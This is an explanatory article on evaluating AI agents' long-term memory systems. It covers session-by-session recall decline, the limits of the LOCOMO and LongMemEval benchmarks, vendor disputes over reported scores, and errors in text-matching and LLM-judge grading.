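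Other material returned by the search can also make the reader worse at using the right evidence. At session 50, GPT-6-luna made errors on 2 to 3% of questions when it received just the relevant messages. When the researchers added the material each system normally supplied, the error rate stayed at 2% for plain search but rose to 20% for Mem0. These questions asked only for a name or number. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead asked for a task that depended on the same fact, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist, so developers should test with tasks as well as questions.

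Zhu and colleagues did not build a repaired system and run it through a full history, so the closest evidence comes from changing models. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6-luna raised accuracy at session 50 from 19% to 87% for self-managed notes, where the model writes the memory. Accuracy rose only from 58% to 62% for plain search, where the model only reads the memory and even a stronger model can't use an entry that the search doesn't return.

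Switching to a newer model can also damage an existing memory. In the system that keeps the latest session plus a summary, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 than when the model stayed the same. Developers should therefore save a copy of the store and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

Some information may not belong in text memory. When GPT-6-luna was given the whole history of a fact that had changed 30 times, it named the current value in 83% of cases but gave the right number of versions in only 6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured record that the software updates with each change.

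The project page for AgingBench's *Your Agents Are Aging Too* still presents the May results, which covered 14 models and included coding agents. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop in recall, 85% over ten sessions. According to AgingBench's *Reference & methodology*, the coding agents' files scored about 0.85 for keeping the facts, but recall ranged from 0.15 to 0.74 because the agents often didn't consult their notes. In another test, final recall was 0.083 with the conversation history deleted and 0.250 without the deletion. Those figures match one and three correct answers out of 12, so this result may rest on very few questions.

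The histories in both versions are artificial, and nobody has yet checked whether agents in ordinary use decline at the same rate.

### What LOCOMO and LongMemEval measure

Developers can use published benchmarks instead of writing their own tasks, but the two most common ones for conversational memory, LOCOMO and LongMemEval, cover only part of what these tests examine. LOCOMO has ten long conversations and 1,986 questions.

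Uddin and colleagues report that 94% of LOCOMO's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. LOCOMO has no questions that depend on an updated or deleted fact, and LongMemEval's questions involve at most two such changes. In their own benchmark, Memora, the average question about a three-month history draws on 28 sessions. A high score on LOCOMO is therefore evidence that an agent can find an isolated fact, but little evidence that it can combine many facts or discard outdated ones.

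Both histories also fit in a modern context window. Penfield Labs (2026) argues in *We audited LoCoMo* that the standard version of LongMemEval therefore tests the context window more than memory. This objection has grown stronger as models have improved. GPT-4o did poorly when it read LongMemEval's full histories, but Zhu and colleagues' newer models had little trouble with histories of similar length. A memory system's score on either benchmark means little unless the developer also reports how the same model does when given the whole conversation.

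The questions don't isolate memory from reasoning either. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that some require inference beyond recall, so a stronger model can raise the score even if the memory hasn't improved. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) notes that many LOCOMO questions share the same supporting messages. A system that adapts as it answers can therefore score higher because it has already processed the evidence.

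Some of LOCOMO's reference answers are wrong. Penfield Labs checked 1,540 questions and found 99 errors (6.4%), including invented facts. Human annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate, with 19 wrong reference answers in 314 questions (6.1%), and *Mnemosyne* (2025) had already reported inaccurate answers. With strict grading, an agent that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%. These errors affect every system, so they may not change which one ranks first when the gap is large, but they make differences of a few points hard to trust.

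The other 446 questions test whether an agent refuses to answer when it should. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of them have no reference answer, so most researchers leave them out.

### The dispute over vendors' scores

Companies that sell memory systems have used LOCOMO to claim that theirs is best. Mem0's 2025 paper reported a top score of about 68% and ranked Mem0 above its competitors, including Zep. Zep replied that the same paper reported about 73% for putting the whole conversation in the context window. Zep argued that a benchmark is too easy to test memory if a memory system loses to this method. It also objected that LOCOMO has missing reference answers and lacks questions about changed facts.

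Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks* argues that reading a long text and keeping a memory are different problems. A memory system has to store information and find it later, while a model given the whole conversation has stored nothing. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a buyer whose conversations fit in the context window. Zep's comparison is the relevant one for that buyer, though it doesn't show which system would do better on much longer histories.

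*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* reports that Letta, the company that maintains MemGPT, also publicly questioned how others had set up LOCOMO and interpreted the results. *ATANT v1.1* cites users who reported in May 2025 and January 2026 that they couldn't reproduce Mem0's scores. These failures don't prove that the original scores were wrong, because small differences in set-up can change the results. The number of runs also varies, as Mem0 averaged its scores over ten runs, while *AIM* (2026) copied its set-up but ran the test once.

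Penfield notes in *Proposal* that each vendor also loads the conversations and prompts the answering model in its own way. Penfield reports that 56% of comparisons between systems on a single type of question are indistinguishable from noise.

Vendors may report different measures. *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, from Vectorize, another company in this market, compares MemPalace's 96.6% on LongMemEval with Zep's 63.8%. MemPalace's figure is how often a correct entry appeared in the first five search results, while Zep's is how often the agent answered correctly. An agent can retrieve a correct entry and fail to use it, so the first measure will often be higher than the second for the same system.

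### Errors in grading

The simplest automatic grader compares the text of an answer with the reference answer. Poikarayil and colleagues checked such grades by hand and found that some correct answers were marked wrong and some wrong answers were accepted. The software rejected "goalie" because the reference was "goaltender". It accepted "rugby union", an outdated value, because the text contained the correct answer, "rugby". Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* gives a similar example of a grader that expects "4" and rejects "$4.00".

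A bug in the grading software can distort the score for a whole category of questions. AutoMem scored 22.2% on questions about time, and its developers thought the system was poor at them. After they corrected how the software compared dates, the score rose to 92.06%. The same software had marked every answer to LOCOMO's refusal questions correct, because it compared each one with an empty reference and counted a match.

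Text matching can work well if the test asks for exact answers. Zhu and colleagues asked only for names and numbers in their main experiments and checked the grades afterwards. Their matching rules rejected correct answers in 0.26% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 0.04%.

Longer answers usually need a language model as the judge. In Memora, a majority vote of three models agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the judges were too strict or too lenient, and lenient judges can hide differences between agents. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that Penfield Labs gave LOCOMO's judge deliberately wrong answers and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It also says the audit's files are public. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 63% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time would score about 85%, and one that is right 70% of the time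 would score about 89%, so a ten-point difference would shrink to about four.

Judges may do better on the mistakes that agents ordinarily make. The annotators for *LazyMem* checked every grade on both benchmarks. After the errors were corrected, the same two systems, both from *LazyMem* itself, still scored highest, excluding a comparison system that was given the right sessions directly.

A developer can measure the judge's errors before relying on it. One way is to have people grade about 100 of the agent's answers without seeing the judge's grades, then count separately how many right answers the judge rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted. The sample should include answers that give an outdated value or leave out a condition, since a lenient judge can easily pass them.
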